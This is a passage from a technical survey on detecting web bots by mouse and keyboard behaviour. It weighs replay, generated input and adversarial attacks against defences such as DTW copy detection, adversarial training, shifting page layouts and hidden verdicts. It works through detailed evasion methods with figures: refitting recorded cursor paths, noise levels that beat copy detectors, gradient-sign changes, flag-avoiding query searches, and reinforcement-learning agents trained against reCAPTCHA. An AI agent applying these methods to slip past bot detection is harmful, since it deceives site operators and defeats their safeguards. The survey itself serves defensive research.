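where p is a point on the recorded path and p′ is its new position. R(θ) rotates the path by the angle between the old and new directions, and s is the new distance divided by the recorded one.

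Suppose a person moved the cursor 300 pixels right, from (100, 200) to (400, 200), passing through (250, 230). A program needs to reuse that path to move the cursor 600 pixels down, from (500, 100) to (500, 700), so it scales the path by 2 and rotates it by 90 degrees. The rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x). Relative to the start, the middle point is (150, 30). Rotation makes it (−30, 150), scaling makes it (−60, 300), and adding the new start puts it at (440, 400). The path now bends 60 pixels away from the straight line instead of 30.

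The formula changes positions but not times, so a path twice as long takes as long as the original. By the version of Fitts' law used earlier, reaching a target 20 pixels wide takes 785 milliseconds from 300 pixels away and 998 from 600. The table shows three ways to time the fitted path:

| | Duration (ms) | Average speed (pixels per second) | Acceleration compared with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
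| Recording, 300 pixels | 785 | 382 | 1 |
| Fitted, same times | 785 | 764 | 2 |
| Fitted, times doubled | 1,570 | 382 | 0.5 |
| Fitted, times multiplied by 1.27 | 998 | 601 | 1.24 |

Only the last version has the expected duration, but it stretches the gaps between events, from about 17 milliseconds to 21 for a recording made at 60 events per second. All three versions double the size of the tremor, and in this example every step becomes an even number of pixels. Rotating the movement causes another problem, because people accelerate differently in different directions.

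To keep such changes small, Zhu and colleagues choose a recording with a similar distance and direction. They say the method preserves human speed profiles and small jitters, but this is true only when s is close to 1. The method also needs a database of recordings large enough to contain a good match for each movement.

### Finding copies with dynamic time warping

The simplest way to compare two paths is to measure the distance between their first points, their second points, and so on. This fails if one recording has an extra event near the start, because every later point is paired with the wrong point on the other path. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead finds the pairing with the lowest total distance. It keeps the points in order but may pair one point with several on the other path.

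Take two very short movements along a line, A with positions 0, 4 and 10, and B with positions 0, 0, 5 and 10. The method fills in a table with one row for each point of A and one column for each point of B. Each cell holds the distance between its two points plus the smallest value among the neighboring cells to the left, above, and diagonally above and to the left:

| | B = 0 | B = 0 | B = 5 | B = 10 |
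|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| A = 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A = 10 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 1 |

For example, the points 4 and 5 are 1 apart, and the smallest neighboring value is 0, so their cell holds 1. The bottom-right cell gives the DTW distance, which is also 1. The best pairing matches A's first point with both of B's zeros, 4 with 5, and 10 with 10. For cursor paths, the calculation uses the straight-line distance between points on the screen.

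A replay that copies the recorded positions exactly has a dynamic time warping (DTW) distance of 0 from the original, even if the program changed the delays between events, because DTW compares positions in order and ignores their timing. A site can therefore flag any session whose distance from an earlier one is below a chosen threshold.

A fitted copy lies elsewhere on the screen, so its coordinates don't match the original's until the site undoes the fitting. The site can do this by moving every path to the same starting point, turning it to the same direction and dividing its coordinates by its straight-line length. In the example above, the middle point of both the recording and the fitted path then becomes (0.5, 0.1). But removing differences in length and direction also makes unrelated human movements look more alike.

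### How closely people repeat themselves

Copy detection works only if people do not nearly repeat their own movements. *ReMouse Dataset* (2023), from York University in Canada, tested this with 100 paid online workers who played a browser game for five minutes. Each round required the same six steps, including left clicks, right clicks and dragging. It treated each round as a session and divided the DTW distances by the time the sessions took.

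No two sessions were identical. The closest two sessions from the same person were 20.38 apart, and the closest two from different people were 21.94 apart. The closest consecutive sessions from the same person were 64.24 apart. People became faster with practice, and their successive sessions tended to become more alike, so a copy detector is most likely to mistakenly flag frequent visitors to a familiar page.

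In this game, people did not repeat whole sessions closely enough to pass for exact copies. A threshold of 10 would have flagged every unchanged replay and none of the 100 workers. However, a small distance is weak evidence of who made the sessions. The researchers conclude that two people's sessions are never closer than two sessions by the same person, but the closest two sessions by different people were far more alike than any person's consecutive sessions.

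A threshold from this experiment may not work elsewhere. A short movement to a familiar button offers fewer chances to vary than a round with six steps. A busy site also compares many more sessions. Having 100 times as many sessions produces about 10,000 times as many pairs, so some will be closer than any pair in the study. The distances depend on the page and on how researchers scale them, so each site would have to measure its own visitors.

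### ReBot and the effect of noise

In *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced ‘Session-Replay’ Web Bots*, Sadeghpour (2023) built ReBot, a program that records a person's session and replays it in a browser. The replayed cursor positions had a dynamic time warping (DTW) distance of 0 from the originals. The timing was less exact, with the cursor averaging about 92% of the person's speed in slow sessions and 98% in fast ones. ReBot also lost about a third of the clicks in a game that required many rapid clicks. For the next experiments, Sadeghpour changed the game so that players mostly hovered over objects.

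In the first of these, 100 online workers played the new version. Sadeghpour's team also played ten sessions as an attacker, and ReBot replayed each one three times. Comparing every pair of sessions with DTW would be slow on a large site, because 10,000 sessions form about 50 million pairs, and comparing two paths of 2,000 events each requires a table of 4 million cells. The team therefore used an autoencoder to compress each session into 64 numbers and compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists are proportional.

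All 30 replays matched their originals at 100%. ReBot did not reproduce speed perfectly, so the compression or the score rounding must have hidden the speed differences. An earlier detector, which compared pictures of the paths, had fully matched only 4 of the 30.

Sadeghpour then wrote a version of ReBot that replaced parts of each recorded path with randomly bent Bézier curves. With 30% of the path altered, no two sessions matched at 100%, so the copy detector caught none of the replays. But a 100% threshold is the easiest to defeat, because any change is enough. A lower threshold, based on how much people's own sessions vary, might still have caught many of the altered copies.

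Adding noise also removes the main advantage of replay, that the movement is human. Sadeghpour trained an LSTM on human sessions and altered replays, and the model classified 93% of the test sessions correctly. It missed 2.5% of the replays and flagged 9% of the human sessions, so on a site where bots are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

The 93% may overstate how well the LSTM would do on new recordings. All the replays came from the same ten sessions, and altered versions of one session could appear in both the training and test data, so the LSTM may have learned to recognize those ten sessions. The same weakness affects a comparison with TimeGAN, which Sadeghpour trained on recorded attacker sessions to generate new ones. The LSTM caught every TimeGAN session after training on others like them. The altered replays were therefore harder to detect than fully generated sessions, though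 the comparison included only one neural generator.

An attacker has to choose the amount of noise without knowing the site's threshold. Too little leaves the copies closer together than a person's own repeated sessions, while too much means the path stops looking human or misses the button. When Sadeghpour altered both the horizontal and vertical positions, the paths became visibly erratic, so the final version changed only the horizontal ones.

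### The cost of more recordings

An attacker can avoid noise by collecting more recordings, but choosing among them at random soon produces copies. If each visit replays one of 1,000 recorded sessions at random, the chance that a session has been repeated reaches 50% after about 38 visits. The same arithmetic gives a group of 23 people an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

Using each recording only once avoids repeats, but the attacker needs one recorded session per visit. For 10,000 visits of two minutes each, people would have to produce about 333 hours of input, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Using public datasets takes less work, but defenders can download the same data and look for matches.

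A program can get more sessions out of its recordings by combining traces from different sessions. *SCRAP* (2020) describes such an attack on systems that verify a user's identity by mouse movements, and Khan and colleagues explain that it reuses the genuine user's input. The individual movements in a combined session are still copies, so a site that compares single movements can find one that repeats. If a visit contains 20 movements, 1,000 recorded movements last for 50 visits before one has to be reused. Movements from different people may also be inconsistent with each other, for example if fast and slow ones alternate.

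However, a site can find a copy only if it has seen both versions. An attacker can prevent this by recording sessions elsewhere and replaying each one only once per site. Sites could still find these copies by pooling their recordings, but they would have to share data about how their visitors move.

### Moving the page's elements

A site can also make old recordings less useful by changing its layout slightly for each visit. Sadeghpour tested a method that randomly shifts visible elements by up to 2% of the screen's width and 5% of its height. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, that is up to 38 pixels horizontally and 54 vertically.

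Suppose a recorded click landed in the center of a button 40 pixels wide and 30 pixels high. If all shifts within these limits are equally likely, replaying the click hits the moved button only about 14% of the time. Unchanged replay is therefore unreliable, though a program that reads the button's new position from the page can refit the path. Shifting elements also makes the page less stable, and some elements, such as menus and footers, can move only a little.

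Moving the elements should also make copies easier to recognize, because people's mouse movements follow the buttons and so vary more between sessions. In Sadeghpour's test with ten people, the distance between each person's most similar sessions averaged 6.16 on the fixed page and 11.51 on the changing one. A site could therefore set a higher distance threshold for flagging copies, and an attacker would have to add more noise to a recording to stay above it.

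But detection did not improve in the full test, which included 100 new workers and 100 altered replays. The LSTM was right 86% of the time on the changing page, compared with 93% on the fixed one. It flagged 16% of the human sessions and missed 12.3% of the replays. According to Sadeghpour, random changes to both the page and the replays made a consistent pattern harder to find.

The LSTM received the cursor's positions but not the positions of the page's elements, so it could not check whether the cursor had gone to where the buttons were. A detector that made this check could identify an old recording even if every movement looked human. The experiment therefore tested only some of the ways a changing page can help detect replayed input. The two accuracies also come from different groups of people.

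### Three layers of defense

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) compared methods against attacks ranging from synthetic movements to replay, using data from two websites the researchers built. It tested three defensive layers: machine-learning models that score behavior, dynamic time warping (DTW) to compare sessions with earlier ones, and a fixed rule that checks whether clicks fit the page.

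A random forest trained on labeled examples caught all the synthetic attacks. It also caught most replays of sessions recorded on the other website, because the two sites' tasks differed in complexity, so a recording from a similar site would probably be harder to catch. Models trained without labels detected these replays poorly, but the click rule worked well because the recorded clicks did not fit the new page.

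When the recording came from the same website, the clicks did fit the page, and the researchers found DTW essential. They recommend combining all three layers because no single layer worked against every attack. A recording made on a site with the same layout and used only once would still be difficult for this combination to detect, because its movements are human, its clicks fit the page and the site has no earlier copy to compare it with.

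## How do adversarial examples work on behavioral classifiers?

An *adversarial example* is an input changed so that one particular model misclassifies it. Generated or replayed input passes a behavioral classifier by resembling human input, but an adversarial example only has to fall on the human side of that model's decision boundary. It may look nothing like human input to a person or to another model. GAN training also uses a detector's errors, but its discriminator keeps learning, whereas a frozen detector has a fixed boundary.

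### The gradient-sign method

An attacker who has the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how quickly the output changes as each input number changes. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, shifts every input number by the same small amount in whichever direction helps the attacker. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, applied it to cursor movements and wrote the change as

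δz = ε × sign(∇ log p(z)).

Here z is the input, p(z) is the probability the model gives to the class the attacker wants, and ∇ is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each number in the gradient, and ε sets the size of the change.

A hypothetical detector uses two features to score movements to a button 600 pixels away: average speed x₁, in units of 500 pixels per second, and duration x₂, in units of 100 milliseconds. It computes s = 2x₁ − x₂, turns s into a probability of automation with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and flags the movement if the probability exceeds 0.5.

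A bot covers the distance in 400 milliseconds at 1,500 pixels per second, so its features are (3, 4). The score s is 2 and the probability of automation is 0.88. The gradient of log p(human) is −0.88 × (2, −1), or (−1.76, 0.88), so the attacker lowers the speed and raises the duration. With ε = 1, the features become (2, 5), s falls to −1 and the probability of automation falls to 0.27, so the detector would now classify the movement as human.

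The score fell by 3, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 2 + 1. Small changes therefore add up when a model has many inputs. If a detector reads 200 numbers from a trace and gives each a weight of 0.1, lowering every number by 0.1 lowers the score by 2.

Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on decision trees, such as those in Wang and colleagues' detector. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker has to use a smoother substitute model or learn from how the detector classifies inputs.

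### From feature values to real events

The changed features in the example describe a movement at 1,000 pixels per second for 500 milliseconds, which covers 500 pixels. No movement to the button can have these features, because the button is 600 pixels away in a straight line. A smaller change would not help, because the path length is 600 − 50ε − 50ε² pixels, which is less than 600 for any positive ε.

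To carry out an attack, the attacker has to turn a list of feature values into an event stream. This means going from *feature space*, the set of all possible feature values, to *event space*, the set of event streams that a browser could really record. The timestamps can't run backward, the cursor has to stay in the window and end on the target, and a key has to go down before it comes up. The attacker's software imposes further limits. Choudhary and colleagues distinguish movement patterns, which an attacker can match, from the structure of the event stream, which an attacker may not be able to match.

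In the example, the attacker can keep the duration at 500 milliseconds and choose a speed of 1,200 pixels per second, which covers exactly 600 pixels. The features are then (2.4, 5), s is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45, so the movement passes. A detector that measured curvature or acceleration would catch it, because the movement is a perfectly straight line at constant speed.

An attacker can also apply the gradient to the positions in a trace instead of its features. The result is at least a sequence of points, but moving one point changes the speed before and after it, and rounding to whole pixels can erase or enlarge a small change. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the same rounding problem in images, whose colors have only 256 levels per channel, while the attacks it studies normally search in much finer steps.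 A real image filter that accepted only valid images was much harder to evade than the paper's laboratory models, presumably for this reason.

### Attacks on mouse-based identity checks

Tan and colleagues attacked identity checks based on cursor movements. They used two public datasets, Balabit with 10 users and TWOS with 23. For each user they trained a support vector machine on 64 features and a neural network on sequences of velocities.

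Their attacker has infected the account owner's computer and can record the owner's mouse. The identity check runs on a remote server, so the attacker can neither inspect the model nor see its verdicts. Tan and colleagues tried three attacks:

- The *statistics-based* attack draws each step from a histogram of the owner's recorded steps and spaces the events by the owner's median time gap.
- The *imitation-based* attack trains a neural network to predict the owner's next cursor position, then lets it continue from a starting point.
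- The *surrogate-based* attack trains a substitute for the identity check, using the owner's movements and those of people from the other dataset. It then alters an arbitrary movement by applying the gradient-sign method to the substitute a fixed number of times.

The table shows the share of artificial movements that the real identity check accepted as the owner's. The imitation figures are for sequences of 100 points that began from a single position.

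| Attack | Balabit, support vector machine | Balabit, neural network | TWOS, support vector machine | TWOS, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitation | 54% | 69% | 39% | 40% |
| Surrogate, recurrent network | 69% | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| Surrogate, simple network | 70% | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| Surrogate of the same type as the target | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |

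Tan and colleagues conclude that neural attacks work better than statistical ones. This holds for both neural-network classifiers, but against the support vector machines, the simple histogram attacks did about as well as the imitation attacks or better.

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look because the identity checks were weak even without an attack. The neural network for TWOS had an equal error rate of 29%, so at the equal-error cutoff it would accept 29% of other people's ordinary movements. The 26% for the statistics-based attack is probably no better than a stranger would achieve without trying to imitate the user.

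A perfect imitation of the owner would pass only as often as the owner does, but an adversarial example can pass more often. On Balabit, the neural network accepted about 70% of the owners' movements and 69% of the imitations, so imitation had little room to improve. The support vector machine accepted about 59% of the owners' movements but 92% of the adversarial ones generated using a surrogate of its own type.

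As with forged typing, none of these numbers measures bot detection, because the checks were never trained on artificial movements. Tan and colleagues also removed clicks from the data, so the altered movements did not have to end on a button.

### Why an attack transfers from one model to another

A surrogate attack works if a change that fools the surrogate model also fools the real one. Tan and colleagues' surrogates accepted 85 to 100% of the movements designed to fool them. The real model accepted far fewer of those movements unless it was the same type of model as the surrogate.

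The two-feature detector, which has weights of 2 for speed and −1 for duration, shows why. If an attacker's surrogate has weights of 3 and −1, the signs match the detector's, so the gradient-sign method gives the same change and the attack transfers in full. If the surrogate instead has weights of 2 and 1, because it has wrongly learned that long durations suggest a bot, the attacker lowers both features, from (3, 4) to (2, 3). This reduces the surrogate's score by 3 but the real score only from 2 to 1, and the detector still flags the movement.

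Gradient alignment is the agreement between two models' gradients. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), a study of radio receivers, lists it as one of three main influences on transfer, along with the target's sensitivity to small changes and the variance of the surrogate's loss (the quantity that training minimizes). When that variance is low, the search is more stable and its results work on more targets.

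In the last row of Tan and colleagues' table, the attacker's surrogate was the same type of model as the target and was trained on data from the same group of users. The model type seems to have mattered more. When the surrogate was trained on the same users' data but was a different type of model, attacks succeeded 22 to 61% of the time, no better than with the other mismatched surrogates. A support vector machine on summary features and a neural network on raw velocities may rely on different properties of a movement.

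Attacks do not seem to transfer better when the surrogate is hard to fool. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and took one from each tenth of the ranking. Correlations between a surrogate's robustness and the success of the transferred attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so a moderate effect remains possible.

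Tan and colleagues suggest using poor transfer between models as a defense. A site could switch at random between several models and compare how often each one raises an alarm. On Balabit, movements designed to fool the support vector machine set off its alarm 8% of the time and the neural network's 66% of the time. For the owners' movements, the rates were 41% and 30%. Rotating the movements to simulate an unusual but innocent change raised both rates slightly. The large gap between the models is therefore a sign of an attack, though an attacker could try to fool surrogates of both types at once.

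### Learning from a score

An attacker with no recordings and no copy of the model can still learn by trial and error if the detector returns a score. Reinforcement learning is a way to train a program, or agent, by rewarding its actions. The agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. After every attempt, training changes the policy in the direction

average over attempts of Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ,

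where Rₜ is the reward that follows step t. Actions that led to high scores become more likely. The gradient here belongs to the agent's own policy, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's.

*Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning* (Akrout, Feriani and Akrout, 2019) describes an agent that learned to get high scores from a commercial scoring service. The agent moved the cursor over a grid toward a checkbox, choosing up, down, left or right at each step, and received the service's score at the end. It did worse when each step covered more pixels.

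This is weak evidence that the agent learned to move like a person. The agent moved in equal steps and controlled only their direction. To reach a target 300 pixels across and 400 pixels down, it had to travel at least 700 pixels instead of the straight-line 500, so its path efficiency was at most 0.71, and every turn was a right angle. A detector that examined the path closely would easily recognize this pattern. Akrout and colleagues also found that the score depended on evidence other than movement, and they did not test an untrained program for comparison.

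Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and colleagues (2022) gave their agents more control in *Captcha me if you can*. Stanislowski's *Assessing Flaws in CAPTCHA Security through Progress in AI* describes three versions. The first moved the cursor in straight segments, the second added curves and delays, and the third could also type and scroll. Learning was harder because the service returned only a few possible scores, with some random variation, and very different attempts could receive the same score.

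The researchers tested the agents on a series of websites. On the last one, they could see only whether the site blocked a session. The most capable agent evaded detection more often than a program that did not learn. But that program also did well when other evidence about the browser was favorable, so only part of the success came from behavior. An agent that had stopped learning scored lower over time, which Stanislowski attributes to its repetitive input.

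Both studies trained agents against a service that the researchers could not retrain. *Web Bot Detection Evasion Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* also retrained the detector. Its bots first learned to evade a fixed detector. The researchers then retrained the detector on the bots' sessions and the bots against the new detector, and the bots evaded it again. The detector used features from the website's visit logs, not cursor movements. In Iliou's related thesis, *Machine Learning Based Detection and Evasion Techniques for Advanced Web Bots*, reinforcement learning changed how the bots browsed, while a separate attack used GANs to generate cursor paths. Neither work shows that a learning agent can keep evading a detector of cursor movements after the detector is retrained.

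More recent work applies the idea of two adapting sides to related problems. Zhu and colleagues describe touch input on phones as a contest in which the detector tries to maximize the measurable difference between agents and people, and the agent tries to minimize it. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day experiment on a social media platform with bots that had learned to adapt to detection, and compared how well people, AI models and combinations of the two recognized them. Those detectors judged account behavior, so the results provide little evidence about mouse and keyboard input.

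### Training a detector on attacks

*Adversarial training* adds attacks to a detector's own training. For each sample, the developer searches for the small change that increases the model's error most, then adjusts the model to classify the changed sample correctly:

minimize over models: average of [maximum over small changes δ of loss(model(x + δ), y)].

Here x is the sample, y is its true label, and the loss measures the model's error. For the two-feature detector, the worst change of size ε lowers a bot's score by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂|), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Training therefore has to find weights that keep bots' scores above the cutoff even after this reduction.

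Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues say in *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) that adversarial training is necessary but insufficient against attackers who see only the classifier's verdicts. Developers usually freeze a model after testing it, which gives an attacker time to find examples that the training missed. Attacks that rely on verdicts also need far more steps than gradient attacks, so including them in training would take too long.

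Training a behavioral classifier against small changes to its input covers only part of what an attacker can do, because a bot's movement only has to reach the button and doesn't have to stay close to an earlier one. With images, a defender can assume that changes are small because an altered image usually has to look like the original.

In *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI* (2024), Qin, Amariucai and colleagues tested this and other defenses on a system that verifies users by their mouse movements. XAI (explainable AI) methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a model's decision. In the dataset, 21 people repeatedly made the same series of ten movements. The researchers trained a separate model to verify each of 18 people and used the other three as attackers.

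In Qin and colleagues' study, the attacker had full access to the identity check and replaced one of the ten movements with an adversarial one. They assumed that a person would have to copy this movement by hand and added random noise to simulate the inaccuracy. Their defense is a *selector*, a second network that passes only two to five of the ten movements to the identity check. It learns to keep movements that identify the owner and drop those an attacker can easily exploit.

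They compared it with adversarial training and with defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's scores so that its output changes less abruptly. The table gives the average accuracy on ordinary data and the share of adversarial samples that each defense caught:

| Defense | Accuracy on ordinary data | Attacks caught | Attacks caught if the attacker knows the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
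| None | 91% | 5% | – |
| Defensive distillation | 90% | 12% | – |
| Adversarial training | 88% | 20% | – |
| Selector, 5 movements | 85% | 46% | 28% |
| Selector, 4 movements | 81% | 66% | 30% |
| Selector, 3 movements | 75% | 67% | 32% |
| Selector, 2 movements | 70% | 72% | 38% |

Much of the selector's benefit may come from ignoring most of the input. A selector that kept two of the ten movements at random would drop the altered one 80% of the time, and one that kept five would drop it 50% of the time. The measured detection rates, 72% and 46%, are close to these figures. When the attacker knew which movements counted, the advantage over adversarial training was much smaller, and it was statistically significant only when the selector kept two movements, at the lenient 10% level.

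The selector also makes more mistakes on ordinary data, and its benefit varied widely between users. With two movements and an attacker who knew the selector, detection ranged from 0 to 100% across the 18 checks.

The result may not apply to bots. The selector favors movements that a person would find hard to copy accurately, and Qin and colleagues' noise represents that human limitation, but a program can send an adversarial movement almost exactly as calculated.

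### Hiding verdicts and limiting attempts

A site can also make it harder for attackers to learn from its verdicts. Attacks that rely on verdicts alone usually start from an input that passes and move toward the one the attacker wants, stopping at the decision boundary. They then try small random changes to find out which way the boundary runs, and repeat. An early method needed more than 100,000 attempts per image, while later ones needed between a few hundred and several thousand.

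Every attempt to fool a behavioral classifier takes time. One method in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests needed a median of 1,752 attempts to alter an image by a set amount. If a cursor attack needed as many and each attempt were a 30-second session, it would take almost 15 hours. If the site scored only ten sessions per visitor per day, it would take about 175 days. An attacker can shorten the wait by using many accounts, so the limit makes the attack harder but not impossible.

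Failed attempts can set an attacker back more than successful ones because the site may block the account. Debenedetti and colleagues found that 50 to 84% of the attempts in existing image attacks were flagged. They then designed attacks that make more attempts but trigger fewer flags.

Suppose the boundary lies somewhere along a line of 10,000 small steps. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it in about 14 attempts, but about half of them get flagged. Moving one step at a time from the safe end may take 10,000 attempts, but only the last gets flagged. A compromise is to move 100 steps at a time until the first flag and then search the last interval step by step, which takes at most about 200 attempts and two flags.

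With such methods, their most efficient attack still needed a median of 103 to 181 flagged attempts per image. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender. However, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents a way to adapt attacks to however many times worse a flagged attempt is for the attacker than an accepted one, so a fixed penalty may only change how the attacker searches. All these measurements come from image classifiers, and the numbers for cursor movements or typing could be very different.

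If a site visibly rejects suspicious attempts, attackers can learn from the rejections what to avoid. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2023) propose giving false answers instead. Their defense for image classifiers compares each new input with earlier suspicious ones and returns the second most likely class if the new input is too similar. They prove that a defense against one leading attack that learns from a classifier's answers must sometimes answer untruthfully, and must be able to answer the same input differently depending on what came before.

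A bot detector has only two possible answers, so giving an attacker a false answer would mean letting a flagged session continue. For instance, an online shop could accept the order and cancel it hours later, leaving the attacker unsure which session caused the cancellation. But people flagged by mistake would also learn of the problem late. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that attackers who adapt can eventually get past any fixed rule for false answers, and concluded that the defense has to adapt too.

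Hiding verdicts and limiting attempts have no effect on the surrogate attacks that Tan and colleagues tested, because the attacker never submits a trial movement to the detector. To defend against these attacks, a site has to keep its model type secret or change it.

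## How fast do behavioral features lose their value?

A behavioral feature loses its value once bots can imitate it. The most direct way to measure how fast this happens would be to leave a detector unchanged on a live site and record its detection rate each month. Nobody seems to have published such a study for mouse or keyboard input.

*Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling* (Gangula, Alluri and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to measuring how fast behavioral features lose their value. It describes a detector on the job site Indeed that scores six features, including how many applications a visitor sends per minute and how long the visitor takes to reach the preview page, but not the shape of cursor movements. The system reduced suspected abuse by 10.23%, according to figures from six weeks after launch. That is a single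 measurement, and the fall could mean that bots gave up or that they learned to evade the detector. Indeed also retrains the model every night on the latest four weeks of traffic, so the results can't show how quickly an unchanged model would become less effective.

Other evidence over calendar time is less direct. Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley (2025), in *Bots Don’t Sit Still*, studied how 2,615 promotional Twitter accounts changed between 2009 and 2020, but they examined the accounts’ posts, not mouse or keyboard input. Cloudflare’s product announcement *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* claims that attackers adapt in days while a detection model goes months between updates.

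Experiments can instead measure the loss by how much effort an attacker needs to defeat a feature. In increasing order of effort, an attacker can use an unmodified automation tool, install a free program that adds curves or random delays, adapt recordings of people, or train a neural network on such recordings. A feature is more durable if it still detects bots after several of these steps. Training a neural generator takes data and skill, but once someone publishes one, later attackers may be able to install it as easily as a hand-written tool.

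### A free cursor tool against a frozen detector

Nilforushan and colleagues tested the detector that Wang and colleagues released, which uses 50 behavioral features to classify each session as human or as one of seven AI agents. They ran 30 sessions for each of 18 combinations of browser and input method. In every session, an AI agent moved the cursor, clicked, typed and scrolled on a test site.

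The table shows the average probability that this frozen detector gave to the human class. The last column gives the AUC of separate detectors that the researchers trained on single movements or typed texts from each generator.

| Generated input | Frozen detector: probability of a human | Retrained detector: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (the software's default input) | 0–22% | – |
| Typing only, hand-written tool | 9–11% | 0.998 |
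| Typing only, KeyboardGen | 2–32% | 0.68 |
| Cursor only, hand-written spline tool | 100% | 0.9999 |
| Cursor only, MouseGen | 98–100% | 0.72 |

A free cursor tool defeated the frozen detector, and a neural network did no better. Changing only the typing did little to evade detection, because the cursor still jumped from one target to the next.

The detector's features explain much of this. They count cursor activity but leave out its speed and acceleration, so any program that moves the cursor gradually will satisfy them. The number of classes may also have helped the attacker, since the detector may by default classify a session that resembles none of the seven known agents as human.

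Speed and acceleration are harder to imitate because they have to be right at every point of a movement and consistent with its length and shape. Using such features, the retrained detector distinguished the spline tool from people almost perfectly. However, unlike the released model, it had also been trained on the tool's output, and it classified single movements instead of whole sessions. To measure how much the missing features mattered, researchers would have to retrain the released model on the spline tool's output, once with its original 50 features and once with speed and acceleration added.

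A site that checks only for the presence of movement loses its protection once attackers take the easiest step, generating any movement at all. Retraining can restore that protection only if the recorded features capture the flaw in the generated input. If a site has stored only the number of mouse events, a retrained detector still can't tell that the cursor moved at the wrong speed.

### From hand-written tools to learned generators

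The retrained detectors in the table add up the results of many small decision trees. For cursor movements, they received 11 features: four for the shape of the path, three for timing and four for speed and acceleration.

An AUC of 0.72 may sound as if the detector kept much of its power, but a site that can tolerate few false alarms loses nearly all of it. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation for single movements, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human traces would catch these shares of bot traces:

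| | Hand-written tool | Neural generator |
|---|---|---|
| One cursor movement | more than 99% | 7% |
| One typed text | 96% | 5% |

A site can recover some of this by combining many traces from a session, as far as the correlation between them allows.

Hand-written cursor tools are also easy to catch without training on bot samples. Two detectors trained only on human movements reached AUCs of 0.99 and nearly 1.00 on the spline tool. The same kinds of detector scored 0.51 and 0.52 on MouseGen. Nilforushan and colleagues report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, so these scores could not have fallen below 0.5.

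Detectors trained on hand-written tools did no better than chance against the neural generators, with an AUC of 0.500 on KeyboardGen's typing and 0.494 on MouseGen's movements. Typing detectors did transfer well between hand-written tools, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.996, so those tools evidently shared faults that KeyboardGen lacked.

An invented example shows why the AUC can fall to 0.5. Suppose people hold each key for 80 to 120 milliseconds and a hand-written tool holds each key for 30. A decision tree trained on both can separate them with one rule, such as a cutoff at 55 milliseconds. If a neural generator also produces hold times of 80 to 120 milliseconds, the tree gives its typing and human typing the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The neural typing may still have an obvious fault in its rollover, but the tree doesn't check rollover because hold time alone was enough to separate the training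 data.

cside's *Catching bots by the way they move* (2026) reports much better results for the company's own detector, which flagged 86 to 100% of movements from seven generators and reached an AUC of 0.999 on one left out of training, but the detector had trained to resist the neural generator in this test, and the human comparison contained only 160 movements.

### How the AUC varies with people and recordings

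The AUC of 0.72 for MouseGen comes from data on three people, one of whom supplied only 32 of the 4,000 pairs of human and generated movements. The AUC for individuals ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, so a detector would barely distinguish MouseGen from one of these people but would distinguish it fairly well from another.

The choice of human recordings had an even larger effect. When Nilforushan and colleagues compared MouseGen with people from Wang and colleagues' browsing data, the AUC rose to 0.99. MouseGen had learned from recordings with about 9 milliseconds between events, whereas the browsing data had about 16. The tasks also differed, so the result doesn't show which difference made MouseGen easier to detect.

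This makes the comparison with hand-written tools somewhat unfair. MouseGen learned from the same dataset that supplied the human test movements, though from different people, so it could learn the recorder's timing and the movement patterns typical of the task. The spline tool did not learn from this data. Part of the gap between 0.72 and 0.9999 may therefore reflect how well each generator fits this one dataset.

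The typing results have a similar problem. In the main test, one hand-written tool ran in a version that did not model hold times. Another ran in a real browser, while the human typing came from an older online study. Either of these could have made the tools easier to recognize, although the excellent transfer between them suggests that they shared real faults.

An attacker can respond by recording people on a page like the target site, at the same event rate, and training a generator on those recordings. This may take much more work. A site has recordings of its own visitors, while an attacker usually has to use public datasets or recruit people. A detector trained on the site's own visitors may therefore remain useful against a generator that looks convincing in a laboratory test.

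### Single features of phone swipes

AUCs for whole detectors do not show which features fail first, but *Turing Test on Screen* breaks down results by feature for phones. Zhu and colleagues recorded people of different ages and five AI agents using 21 apps, all on the same phone model so that differences between devices could not reveal the agents. They described each swipe with 24 features and found the best single cutoff on each for telling agents from people.

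The table shows the accuracy of these cutoffs for swipes in social media apps, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers either replaced the agents' straight swipes with B-splines or fitted human recordings to the same start and end points. They did this fitting on stored swipes and during new, live runs.

| Feature or detector | Unmodified | B-spline | Fitted recordings, stored swipes | Fitted recordings, live runs |
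|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum deviation from a straight line | 99.7% | 76% | 62% | 55% |
| Path efficiency | 99% | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| Duration | 86% | 85% | 55% | 69% |
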